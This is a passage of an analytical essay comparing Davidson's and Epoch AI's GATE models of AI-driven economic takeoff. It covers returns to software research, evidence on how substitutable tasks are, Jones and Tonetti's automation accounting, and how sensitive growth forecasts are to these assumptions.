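| Software research | Returns to research | Value that must exceed 1 | Change in growth rate after a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, documentation | 1.25 | 0.81 | −5% |
| GATE, technical paper | 0.44 | 0.28 | −41% |
| Davidson's simplest sector | 1.25 | 1.25 | +58% |

The two conditions differ because of capital. When software efficiency doubles, a fixed stock of chips in Davidson's model runs twice as many AI researchers. In GATE, it runs twice as many digital workers, but because the buildings and machines stay the same, output and the research budget each rise by only 57%. If α and μ were both 0, the two conditions would be identical.

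The result changes if capital can grow. Suppose the planner invests a constant share of output in capital, so that in the long run capital grows as fast as output. The condition becomes (λ/φ) · (1−α−μ)/(1−α) > 1, and the thresholds fall:

| | No fixed factor (μ = 0) | Strong fixed factor (μ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital fixed | λ/φ above 1.54 | λ/φ above 2.86 |
| Capital grows with output | λ/φ above 1 | λ/φ above 1.86 |

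GATE's condition is therefore the same as Davidson's when there is no fixed factor and enough time to expand capital. This case fits the documentation's explanation of λ/φ, in which Epoch AI states that returns that stay above 1 produce hyperbolic growth, meaning growth that keeps accelerating. The two conditions differ in the months after full automation, when capital has had little time to expand. The choice between the two kinds of research sector therefore matters most for a rapid takeoff.

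If the number of chips can grow as well, and there is no fixed factor, output growth can accelerate even when returns to research are low. People can then accumulate every input to production, and better chips and algorithms increase the amount of AI labor that each unit of output buys. GATE's steep adjustment costs for chips slow this process.

The caps have a larger effect than any of these thresholds. With chips and capital fixed, a tenfold improvement in software raises the research budget 4.5-fold. At the default λ, this speeds up progress by at most 23%, even if φ is 0 and ideas don't get harder to find. But the same improvement covers a quarter of the distance to the software cap, which cuts the growth rate by at least 25%. In GATE's default setup, software progress on fixed chips and capital would therefore slow from the start. To make it accelerate, a user would have to raise λ or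 the cap, since lowering φ isn't enough.

### What reviewers said about research in GATE

Ryan Greenblatt came closest to raising the missing tasks. He spent about three hours on his review and skimmed some sections, so part of his criticism concerns the paper's clarity. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he says he couldn't tell how the model handles several of the hardest questions about takeoff. One was how AI systems become more effective at research as developers train them with more compute. In the equations, this happens only through output and investment. Another was how returns to software research fall near the limits, which the caps cover.

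Greenblatt tried the online version and thought, though he wasn't certain, that he disagreed with the modeling choices and couldn't adjust the parameters to compensate. He seems to be right about the parameters. A user can make research more productive from 2025 onward, but can't delay the increase until AI is able to do research. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considers most likely.

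Greenblatt also pointed out that the model has no compute for research experiments, although he believes developers use more compute for experiments than for training or for useful work by finished systems. In GATE, the planner can use compute only to train AI or to run it on tasks in goods production, so a shortage of chips can't directly hold back software research.

The economist Ben Golub, who wrote the other review that Epoch AI published, didn't object to the lack of tasks in GATE's research sectors. He praised GATE for separating better algorithms from better hardware and believed that nobody had done this before, but Davidson's model also separates them.

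Golub was more interested in who decides how much research to fund. A company captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries, so it may invest less than GATE's planner would. GATE's optional "R&D wedge" setting represents this by dividing research spending by a constant. With the default λ, a wedge of 5 slows progress by only about 20% for a given budget. Epoch AI calls the setting quite conservative because it makes research less effective for society as well as less profitable for the company. Golub added that companies may instead do too much AI research, since others bear part of the risk it creates. He recommended studying taxes and subsidies that would raise or lower investment.

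Epoch AI thanked both reviewers in the launch post, *GATE*, but didn't answer Greenblatt's questions about research there. In the post and the paper, it instead discusses the model's omission of progress in technologies other than AI. It left out such progress partly because growth could then become infinite, and a planner can't sensibly compare investment plans that all lead to unlimited consumption. That reason doesn't apply to AI research, because the model's caps on chips and algorithms already rule out infinite growth.

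As of December 2026, the documentation still gives the same research equations and caps. Epoch AI plans to treat general productivity growth more realistically in future versions, but this wouldn't by itself add tasks to hardware and software research.

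## What evidence is there that tasks in the economy are complements?

Both models set ρ for goods below zero, at about −0.5 in Davidson's and −0.65 in GATE. Economists have plenty of evidence that broad inputs such as capital and labor are poor substitutes for each other. They have much less evidence about individual tasks, partly because official statistics record wages and output for industries and occupations, but not for tasks such as checking an invoice.

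### Where the two values come from

Davidson chose his values largely by judgment. His thought experiment about copied minds concerns how well thinking can replace equipment, so it supports a value for the outer ρ but provides little evidence about how well one cognitive task can substitute for another. The natural evidence for that comes from past automation, such as farming's shrinking share of GDP. If tasks were good substitutes, the ones that machines made cheap should have taken a growing share of spending. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, cognitive work also earns a shrinking share once AI makes it abundant.

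The farming example is weaker evidence than it looks. People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so farming would probably have shrunk as a share of the economy even if food had not become cheaper. The example also compares whole industries rather than the individual tasks within them.

The appendix to *GATE* cites a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which puts the long-run elasticity of substitution for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch AI converted both ends of this range to ρ, giving −1.22 and −0.15, and took the average, which it reports as about −0.65 (the exact average is −0.69). Averaging the elasticities first would have given −0.52, close to Davidson's value, so the difference between the two models' defaults means very little.

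Differences within the published range of elasticities have a large effect on the models' results. When AI can do half of all tasks and workers can move freely between tasks, the ceiling on the bundle of tasks is 3.5 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.45 and 207 times at 0.87. The highest ρ that GATE allows is −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83, so users can't test the top of the published range or see what would happen if tasks were substitutes.

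### Why other elasticities can't stand in for the one between tasks

Knoblach and colleagues' estimates concern capital and labor. Economists have also studied substitution between industries and between occupations, but each of these elasticities reflects something besides substitution between tasks:

| What the estimate compares | Example | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | Farming and health care | Richer people buy different things |
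| Occupations | Accountants and lawyers | Each occupation mixes many tasks, and the mix can change |
| Capital and labor | Checkout machines and cashiers | Firms hand more tasks to machines when wages rise |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain the problem with the last case. If wages rise at a supermarket, the owner can rely a little more on the tasks machines already do, and can also buy machines for tasks that people do now. An estimate of how readily capital replaces labor includes both responses, but the elasticity between tasks includes only the first, so it must be lower.

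Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are therefore an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues that argues for an average of 0.3, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. If the task elasticity is lower than these estimates, GATE's 0.61 and Davidson's 0.67 are probably too high, and tasks are stronger complements than in either model.

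GATE has a further problem. It keeps capital outside the bundle of tasks, so an estimate of substitution between capital and labor would apply most directly to the outer function, which combines capital with that bundle. Epoch AI sets the elasticity there to 1, which assumes that capital and labor are fairly good substitutes, but it uses evidence that they are poor substitutes to set the elasticity between tasks.

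### Seventy years of automation in the United States

Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, try to measure how much of past growth came from automation. They combine tasks in a CES function, as Davidson and Epoch AI do, but any task can use either machines or people:

output of task i = machine productivity × capital + human productivity × labor

Both productivities can differ between tasks and change over time. A firm hands a task to machines once they can do it more cheaply. At that moment the two options cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have. Growth in total factor productivity is then

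baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

where baseline growth is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any general improvement that has nothing to do with automation.

The study covers American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. Its data on output, productivity and income shares come from government statistics. There are no statistics on which tasks were automated, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how automated each one was in each decade. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over 1.7% of the tasks that people still did each year.

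Jones and Tonetti then ask how much growth the economy would have lost if machines had kept improving but had never taken on another task:

| Sector | Productivity growth per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | Growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
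| Retail trade | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

The last two columns are lower limits. The loss is largest for private business because the freeze starts in 1950 instead of 1987 and has more time to take effect. Without new automation, the tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42%. Better machines would then have barely raised output.

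These results assume that tasks are complements. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity to 0.3 (ρ = −2.3) rather than estimating it. Besides the estimates for capital and labor, they offer one direct piece of evidence, which is that the share of business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power became vastly cheaper and more plentiful. Computers also took on new tasks, which should have raised their share, so the fall is good evidence of complementarity. But the share had risen in the late 1990s while prices were falling, and the figures date from 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI data centers.

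Their data also suggest that tasks are complements. In private business, the productivity of capital, measured in the usual way, fell by 1.0% a year while that of labor rose by 2.3%. Machines are unlikely to have got worse, but automation has this effect if tasks are complements, because it spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates people on fewer. If tasks were substitutes, spreading capital over more of them would have raised its measured productivity. Capital's productivity also fell in retail trade and software, though it rose in agriculture and computers and was almost flat in motor vehicles.

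### Do the data fit Davidson's and Epoch AI's values?

Although Jones and Tonetti don't estimate the elasticity, their accounting can show which values are plausible. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, which raises labor's productivity by

x / (1 − σ)

a year, where x is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over. (This is the growth rate of the ceiling on output from unlimited AI, since that ceiling is proportional to (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)).) With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, it comes to 2.4%. Labor's productivity grew at only 2.3%, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%.

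A higher elasticity makes the effect of automation larger and the baseline lower. The table below applies the same calculation to the two takeoff models' values. The last column shows the results if ChatGPT counted twice as much automation as there actually was.

| Elasticity between tasks | Baseline growth per year | Baseline growth if automation was half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | −0.1% | 1.1% |
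| 0.5 | −0.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.61 (GATE) | About −1.8% | About 0.3% |
| 0.67 (Davidson) | About −2.6% | About 0% |

If Davidson's elasticity and ChatGPT's count were both right, everything other than automation would have made American workers about 85% less productive since 1950. That is very hard to believe, so either the true elasticity is well below Davidson's or ChatGPT counted too much automation. If the true rate of automation was half as high, Davidson's and Epoch AI's elasticities would fit the data about as well as Jones and Tonetti's does.

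ChatGPT's count therefore matters as much as the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti call it a "heroic measurement", and in their January 2026 draft they warned that it was the "key 'weak link'" in their results. If they halve the automation rate at an elasticity of 0.3, the lower limit on machines' lead over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which removes most of the case that automation drove growth.

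The calculation also assumes that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's observation that what is hard for people, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines. If machines instead took over tasks that used little labor, the baseline could be higher and the data would allow a higher elasticity.

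### How the remaining human tasks slow growth

Jones and Tonetti begin their look at the future with a simple case. If AI makes an unlimited amount of some tasks, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP that paid for those tasks beforehand. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. They assume that cognitive tasks account for a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by about 19% at their elasticity.

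Davidson's fourfold increase from unlimited cognitive labor follows from the same formula, with a share of a half and an elasticity of 0.67. Most of the disagreement comes from the elasticity. Combining Davidson's elasticity with Jones and Tonetti's share gives an increase of 125%, while combining their elasticity with his share gives 35%.

In their full model, AI can also automate research. As in GATE, output pays for research, so one automated share covers both goods and ideas. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds:

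- **The past continues:** machines improve as they have in private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth.
- **Everything improves like computers:** growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

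They also vary whether machines eventually do all tasks, never do the last 3%, or approach full automation without reaching it. At the slower speed, these cases look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if people keep 3% of tasks, it falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. As an example of such a remaining task, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers invert matrices at enormous speed.

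The January draft used an elasticity of 0.5. In Jones and Tonetti's slides from that month, this made the feedback between ideas and automation strong enough for growth to explode eventually, even if people always kept a vanishing share of tasks. At 0.3, the feedback is slightly too weak for that, and growth rises slowly toward 19% a year. Income in 2060 was 19% above trend in the draft, compared with 13% in the later version. Changing the elasticity can therefore greatly change the model's long-run growth while making little difference to the next few decades.

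The slow growth comes from the pace of automation as well as from complementarity. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, they need about 40 years to take over half of them. At the computer industry's rate, they need about 17. Davidson and Epoch AI tie automation to effective compute, which grows much faster. Someone could accept an elasticity of 0.3 and still expect a rapid takeoff, because at that elasticity automating 99% of tasks would raise the ceiling on the bundle to about 700 times its original level.

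The pace is also a large part of the dispute in Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which responds to a talk by Jones. In Jones's fastest scenario at the time, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because automation could come earlier than Jones allows. Data on past automation can't settle this, since they disagree about whether AI will break with the past.

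### One elasticity for every pair of tasks

Davidson and Epoch AI both assume that every pair of tasks in the bundle is equally substitutable. In reality, some pairs are easier to substitute than others. A clinic that treats tumors can find them with scans or blood tests, and more of one makes up fairly well for less of the other, but neither can replace surgery.

Suppose the three tasks count equally at the start and staff stay at their old tasks. The elasticity of substitution is 2 between the two kinds of diagnosis and 1/3 between diagnosis and surgery. The table compares the clinic's output, starting from 1, with the output from a CES function that uses ρ = −0.5 for every pair of tasks.

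| Tasks that AI does without limit | Clinic's output | Output with a single ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| Surgery | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| Scans and blood tests | 1.7 | 9 |
| Scans and surgery | Unlimited | 9 |

Automating two of the three tasks either raises output by 70% or removes the limit on output, depending on which two are automated. Unlimited blood tests add nothing once scans are unlimited. No single value of ρ can reproduce this, because a single ρ makes output depend on how many tasks AI does, not on which ones.

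An average ρ is most misleading when AI takes over tasks in an unusual order. If AI is good at many tasks that can replace each other but can't do the few that are indispensable, the models overstate its early effect and then understate the jump when it learns the indispensable ones. An elasticity that economists estimate from past automation has the same weakness, because it describes the tasks machines have already taken over and may not fit the ones that remain.

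Davidson allows for one such difference by separating equipment from cognitive work. Epoch AI says in *GATE* that tasks could have "complicated patterns of complementarity and substitutability", but it doesn't model them. Modeling them would require an elasticity for each group of tasks, and even the average elasticity is uncertain.

The order of tasks within a job matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes production as a sequence of steps. A firm can leave a step to a person, give the person AI help, or let AI carry out several neighboring steps as a chain. Suppose AI is good at the first and third steps of a job but slightly worse than a person at the second. Handing the work to a person and back may cost more than the person's extra skill is worth, so the firm may give all three steps to AI. The usual rule that each task should go to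 whoever has the comparative advantage in it can therefore fail. A small improvement in AI can also produce a large gain if it lets AI complete a chain. A CES function can't represent this, because it doesn't depend on which tasks are adjacent.

Neither of these 2026 studies measures how easily one task can replace another as AI spreads. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution, and Demirer and colleagues offer a theory of how firms arrange work. Estimates for AI research labs are for a different production function. A direct estimate for goods would need data on what firms pay for individual tasks and how much of each they use, before and after AI makes some tasks cheaper.

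### A fixed list of tasks

New technology creates work as well as automating it. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) models an economy in which machines take over existing tasks while new versions of tasks appear that people do better than machines. In the model, automation lowers employment and labor's share of income, and new tasks raise both. The FTM and GATE use a fixed list of tasks, so they include automation but not the creation of new tasks.

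If every task is necessary and tasks are complements, simply adding tasks to either model would lower output, because the same people would be spread more thinly. With n tasks, L people and no AI, output is proportional to L · n^(1/ρ − 1). At ρ = −0.5, making the list of tasks 10% longer would cut output by a quarter, so nobody would want the new tasks. Nakamura and Zeira avoid this problem by assuming an elasticity of substitution above one.

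Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a tractor that satellites help to steer. In the model, a better procedure makes people or machines more productive at the task. This works well for farming but less well for computer repair, which they themselves give as an example of a new task. They also tried a model in which new products bring new tasks, and many of its predictions were the same.

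A related defense of Davidson's list is that new tasks are new uses of abilities people already had. Running a company's social media accounts is a job that didn't exist in 1990, but it consists of writing, planning and judging what an audience will like. Because Davidson defines tasks as small steps, most new jobs probably break down into old steps. If AI can do every cognitive step, it can also do new combinations of them, so this is a good defense of his conclusions about full automation.

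It is less convincing for the years before that. New jobs are likely to draw on whatever AI still can't do, which makes those abilities more important than Davidson's 2020 weights imply. If AI can do 80% of tasks by the old weights, and new jobs double the weight of the remaining 20%, the automated share falls to 67%. At ρ = −0.5, the ceiling on the bundle then falls from 125 times its original level to 27 times.

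Davidson advises lowering ρ to allow for new tasks. This reduces the ceiling, but it is a crude correction because it makes all tasks stronger complements from the first year of the simulation. New tasks would appear gradually, and only some would be essential. A weight that shifts toward human tasks as automation proceeds would represent this more accurately.

Some work may also stay with people because others want a person to do it. Jones and Tonetti mention professional sports and running a kindergarten class, and a society could decide to keep human judges even if AI reached better verdicts. Treating new tasks as new uses of old abilities doesn't answer this objection, because people could still want a person to do the work even if AI had every ability it requires.

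## How much do the growth and takeoff forecasts change with the production function?

The substitution parameter ρ strongly affects how much AI adds to output at a given level of automation. It has less effect on how long takeoff lasts, which depends mainly on how much effective compute full automation needs and how fast effective compute grows. When tasks are complements, extra digital workers eventually add almost nothing to output, but automating new tasks still brings most of its gain. Both models' growth forecasts therefore depend heavily on how quickly the automated share, f, rises.

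### When AI adds more than rising human investment

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a Cobb-Douglas production function to estimate the share of tasks AI must perform before it adds more than rising human investment does. With effective compute growing at 100% a year, this threshold is about 25% in software and hardware research and 45% in chip spending. These figures are slightly too high, because they count human investment in full even after AI has taken over some of the tasks. If the 25% annual growth in human investment in software research counts only for the tasks people still do, the threshold is the share f at which f × 100% = (1 − f) × 25%, which is 20%.

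Complements push the thresholds the other way, and by much more, because AI's growth then counts in proportion to its share of the CES sum instead of f:

share = f^(1−ρ) · N^ρ / [ f^(1−ρ) · N^ρ + (1−f)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ ]

With f = 0.5, N = 100, L = 1 and ρ = −0.5, this is 9%, as in the earlier example, compared with 50% under Cobb-Douglas.

For AI to match rising human investment, its share has to reach about 25% in research and 44% in chip spending. The value of f at which this happens depends on how many digital workers there are. The table uses ρ = −0.5 and leaves capital's share at its starting level:

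| Digital workers per person | Threshold in research | Threshold in chip spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, any number | 25% | 44% |
| 1 | 32% | 46% |
| 10 | 51% | 65% |
| 100 | 69% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 89% |

The threshold rises with the number of digital workers because, once their work is plentiful, further growth in their number adds less. By this calculation, a threshold of about 35%, Davidson's guess for software research, would require only slightly more than one digital researcher per human researcher. But in his best-guess case, digital researchers outnumber human ones by millions to one at full automation. His 35% guess probably includes the growth from AI taking over new tasks, which the table leaves out.

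The effect is even stronger for world output, because capital is a bottleneck too. With f = 0.6, ρ = −0.5 on both levels, 100 digital workers per person and no new capital, AI adds 3.6% a year, compared with 30% under Cobb-Douglas.

### Why automation has to keep spreading

Suppose f stays at 50% while the number of digital workers grows at 100% a year, compounded continuously, so it increases tenfold every 2.3 years. At ρ = −0.5, AI's share of the sum falls from 9% to 3% after one tenfold increase and to 1% after two, and growth from AI falls with it. Under Cobb-Douglas, AI would keep adding 50% a year indefinitely.

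Automating new tasks, by contrast, has a similar effect under both production functions. From the same starting point, moving one more percentage point of tasks to AI raises the bundle by 4.9% at ρ = −0.5 and by 4.6% under Cobb-Douglas. This is because the human tasks are the scarce ones when tasks are complements, and automation lets people concentrate on fewer of them.

The next table compares the size of the bundle, relative to an economy without AI, in three cases. Each case starts with half the tasks automated and 100 digital workers per person, and has runtime compute growing as fast as training compute. The last two columns use the rule in Davidson's code for spacing tasks across the FLOP gap.

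| Growth in effective compute | f stays at 50% | f rises, gap of eight orders of magnitude | f rises, gap of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Tenfold | 7.5 | 15 | 35 |
| Hundredfold | 7.8 | 41 | 1,640 |

With a gap of four orders of magnitude, f reaches 72% after the first tenfold increase and 94% after the second, compared with 61% and 72% for a gap of eight. Growth accelerates in both cases because each point of automation adds more when fewer human tasks remain. It fades only in the case where f stops rising. Under Cobb-Douglas, the bundle would grow from 20 to 63 and then 200 even if f stayed at 50%.

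So a forecaster who accepts strong complementarity can still expect growth to accelerate, as long as larger training runs keep extending the range of tasks AI can do. But if they expect AI to stall at 50% of tasks, they must also expect almost no further growth from AI.

### What Davidson's 2023 forecasts depended on

Davidson's 2023 simulation gave a median date of 2043 for full automation, but a tenth of the runs reached it before 2030 and at least a tenth had not reached it by 2100. Most of this spread comes from inputs outside the production functions.

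In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson reports a second set of runs in which the median training requirement for full automation was about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The median date moved forward to late 2033, and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. He also gives dates for three single runs, which change the training requirement and the FLOP gap together:

| Training needed for full automation | FLOP gap, in orders of magnitude | Full automation |
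|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 3 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 6 | 2050 |

A thousandfold change in the requirement moves the date by only about six years, partly because the gap widens as the requirement rises, making the earlier tasks easier to automate. If AI can make up for too little training by thinking longer, the best-guess date is about another five years earlier.

Davidson ranked the inputs by moving each one from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the rest fixed. The training requirement mattered most for takeoff speed, followed by the FLOP gap. The next three were the penalty for running research in parallel, the returns to software research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work. A parameter of the task-based production functions, which sets how much the tasks AI can't yet do hold back research, came sixth. The corresponding parameter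 for goods production isn't among the seven he lists.

The summary ranks these effects but doesn't give their size in years. Davidson's other results do limit how much a lower ρ can lengthen takeoff. AI's own work shortens his best-guess takeoff from about twelve years to five. Lowering ρ can only remove part of that contribution, so it can't stretch takeoff beyond twelve years, though inputs that change the distance itself can.

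Within that limit, ρ still considerably affects the pace of research. In one of Davidson's examples, AI can do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy. Unlimited digital researchers could then multiply the amount of research by at most 2.8 at ρ = −1, by 4.6 at −0.5 and by 13 at −0.25. Takeoff time varies less than one might expect from these figures, because research is only one source of growth in the largest training run. Developers also spend more on chips and use a larger fraction of the world's chips at once, neither of which requires AI to do research.

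The parallel-research penalty, which ranks above ρ, applies before research turns into progress. Its effect depends on the other inputs. In a comment on *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a reader reported that with the penalty at 0.7, full automation came in 2027 under the aggressive settings and in 2040 under the best-guess settings. The reader also found that lowering it to 0.1 made an even bigger difference under the cautious settings.

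The outer ρ mostly affects forecasts for the period after full automation. In the summary, Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited cognitive labor with fixed capital would raise GDP about sixfold, compared with fourfold in the full report. With capital's share at 50%, sixfold implies an outer ρ of about −0.39, and fourfold implies −0.5. In the summary he also puts the limit for hardware research at about a hundredfold, which implies a ρ of about −0.26 if capital's share is 30%. This fits his view that equipment holds back research less than it holds back the production of goods.

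For world output, the median results from the simulation look like this:

| Years before full automation | Time for world output to double, in years | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 170% |

Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high, because the simulation puts AI to work the moment it is able to do a task.

Davidson's own probabilities for takeoff speed are more spread out than the simulation's. He kept a median of three years, but gave a 10% chance to a takeoff shorter than about four months and 10% to one longer than twenty years. The short end reflects his estimate of a roughly 6% chance that AI abilities jump substantially around the human level, which a smooth curve can't represent. At the long end, he expected delays in gathering data, putting AI to use and moving people to new work to lengthen takeoff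 by about 30% in general.

In the fastest 1% of runs, AI could do every cognitive task by the autumn of 2025, which didn't happen. But the central date of 2043 now looks late by Davidson's own method. He threw out any run that implied AI could already do more than 5% of research tasks when he was writing, and a later update of the simulation put AI at about 20% of AI research tasks in 2025. In the update, full automation requires about 2×10^32 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, that is a quarter of the way from the lower to the higher of the median requirements in Davidson's two sets of runs, and simple interpolation between the two sets' dates gives about 2036. This is rough, since the update changed other inputs too, but the revision came from evidence about training requirements and not from a new view of the production function.

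### How GATE produces growth above 20%

In the launch post, *GATE*, Epoch AI reported growth at 2 to 20 times the historical rate, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. Potlogea and Ho write that, with the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, which this literature usually defines as "explosive", requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

These rates surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back for longer. They tested the result by switching on three frictions together:

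- The R&D wedge is 10, to represent developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never get past 30% of tasks, and a 50% chance that it can eventually do everything.
- People whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

With all three frictions, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as high as the fastest rates East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century. Growth in the default run must have been between 20% and 30% at that point, judging by the automation levels at which it passed those two rates. Even with the frictions, growth became explosive around full automation.

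Potlogea and Ho also say that much lower values of ρ typically fail to prevent large accelerations. The production function shows why. Assume that digital workers are unlimited and that capital grows as fast as output. The growth rate that comes from automation is then

(share of the remaining tasks that AI takes over each year) × (1 − 1/ρ)

if people move freely. If they can't move, the last factor is −1/ρ. Suppose AI can do 40% of tasks and is gaining five percentage points a year, which is 8.3% of the tasks that remain:

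| ρ between tasks | Growth if people move | Growth if people can't move |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (highest that GATE allows) | 50% | 42% |
| −0.5 (Davidson) | 25% | 17% |
| −0.65 (GATE's default) | 21% | 13% |
| −2.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 12% | 4% |
| −5 (lowest that GATE allows) | 10% | 2% |

In the middle column, growth can't fall below 8.3%, however strongly tasks complement each other. People who leave the automated tasks add to the work done on all the others, and that gain doesn't depend on ρ. When people can't move, this lower limit no longer applies, and strong complements bring growth back to ordinary levels. Testing ρ and labor mobility one at a time therefore understates how much they can reduce growth together. The three frictions include immobile workers, but Potlogea and Ho describe no run that combines them with a much lower ρ.

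The default row is close to GATE's results both with and without the frictions. The match is partly luck, because the frictions also reduce investment, which slows automation. If capital stayed fixed, all the figures would be about a third lower.

In GATE, each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds 15 points, so it has to grow only 2.2-fold a year to add five points a year. The planner can easily manage this, because it puts about a quarter of world output into AI from the first year.

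### Is such growth credible?

In GATE's default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely. In a podcast episode titled *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) put the chance at about one in a thousand.

Fradkin points to parts of the economy that are slow to change whatever AI can do. Builders can't add to the housing stock that fast, new treatments need clinical trials, and patients may not accept robot surgeons straight away. Benzell thinks a bigger difficulty over two years is that world output can grow by 23% only if the average sector does. The world economy includes people who dig ore by hand in Africa and millions of low-paid cleaners in India, and he sees no way for AI to raise their output by that much in two years.

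A jump from 3% growth to 23% would shorten the doubling time of world output by a factor of seven. By comparison, Davidson finds in the *Takeoff speeds report* that none of the last five doublings was even twice as fast as the one before it. He still doesn't rule out a jump of about that size during the transition to full automation, and gives more than a 20% chance that one doubling will be over eight times as fast as the one before. He also cites research suggesting that the doubling time may have fallen by a factor of more than four around the invention of agriculture.

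The 2027 figure is a weak test of the production function because it follows from investment that nobody made. GATE's planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho defend this number by arguing that the world pays about $50 trillion a year for labor, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years could be worth a great deal. They struggle to explain why real investors spend so much less. Making it harder for developers to profit from their research barely changed investment in the model's first year, and adding uncertainty about how far automation can go reduced it only from 24% of world output to 15%. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may know something about the cost of automation that the model leaves out. Only the second explanation would require changing GATE's account of production.

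Benzell and Fradkin object to the production function itself. They doubt that one elasticity describes every pair of tasks, and Benzell wouldn't know how to begin estimating it for trimming hedges and driving buses. Fradkin adds that automating a task may do little for productivity. For example, software now writes most of their podcast's transcript, but without it they probably wouldn't have a transcript. Davidson's weights handle this case reasonably well, since a task that nobody was paid to do in 2020 gets zero weight. The objection applies more strongly to GATE, which gives every task the same weight.

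Other critics think that GATE's growth rates are too low, because it leaves out general technological progress and the possibility that AI software could rapidly improve itself without more chips or a larger economy. Potlogea and Ho see the criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence. They think nobody should be nearly certain whether growth will exceed 30% a year this century, and they are especially puzzled by economists who are sure that AI will have little effect. As an example of a low forecast, they cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2% over ten years.

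They also warn that someone who keeps adding bottlenecks to a model until it produces ordinary growth may only be forcing the answer they wanted. That is a fair point about method, but the missing bottlenecks are still real. The most important is slow adoption. In GATE, AI starts doing a task as soon as it is able to and there is enough compute to make it worthwhile. If firms and households take years to reorganize around AI, f in the growth formula has to be the share of tasks AI actually does, which may rise much more slowly than the share it could do.

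Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business has automated 1.7% of its remaining tasks a year in the past, about a fifth of the pace in the table above. At this slower pace, GATE's own production function gives growth of 4.3% a year if people move freely, or 2.4% with Jones and Tonetti's lower elasticity of substitution. At the faster pace, the same two elasticities give 21% and 12%. Switching between the elasticities changes growth by a factor of about 1.8, while switching between the two rates of automation changes it by a factor of five. Most of the disagreement over GATE's growth rates is therefore about how fast people will hand their tasks to AI, which can't be settled by estimating ρ.

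## Can software research speed itself up when the number of chips is fixed?

Once AI can do all the work of AI research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers find better algorithms. If each round of this loop is faster than the last, AI could improve enormously without any more chips. Forethought, the research organization that published Davidson's later work on the subject, calls this a "software intelligence explosion".

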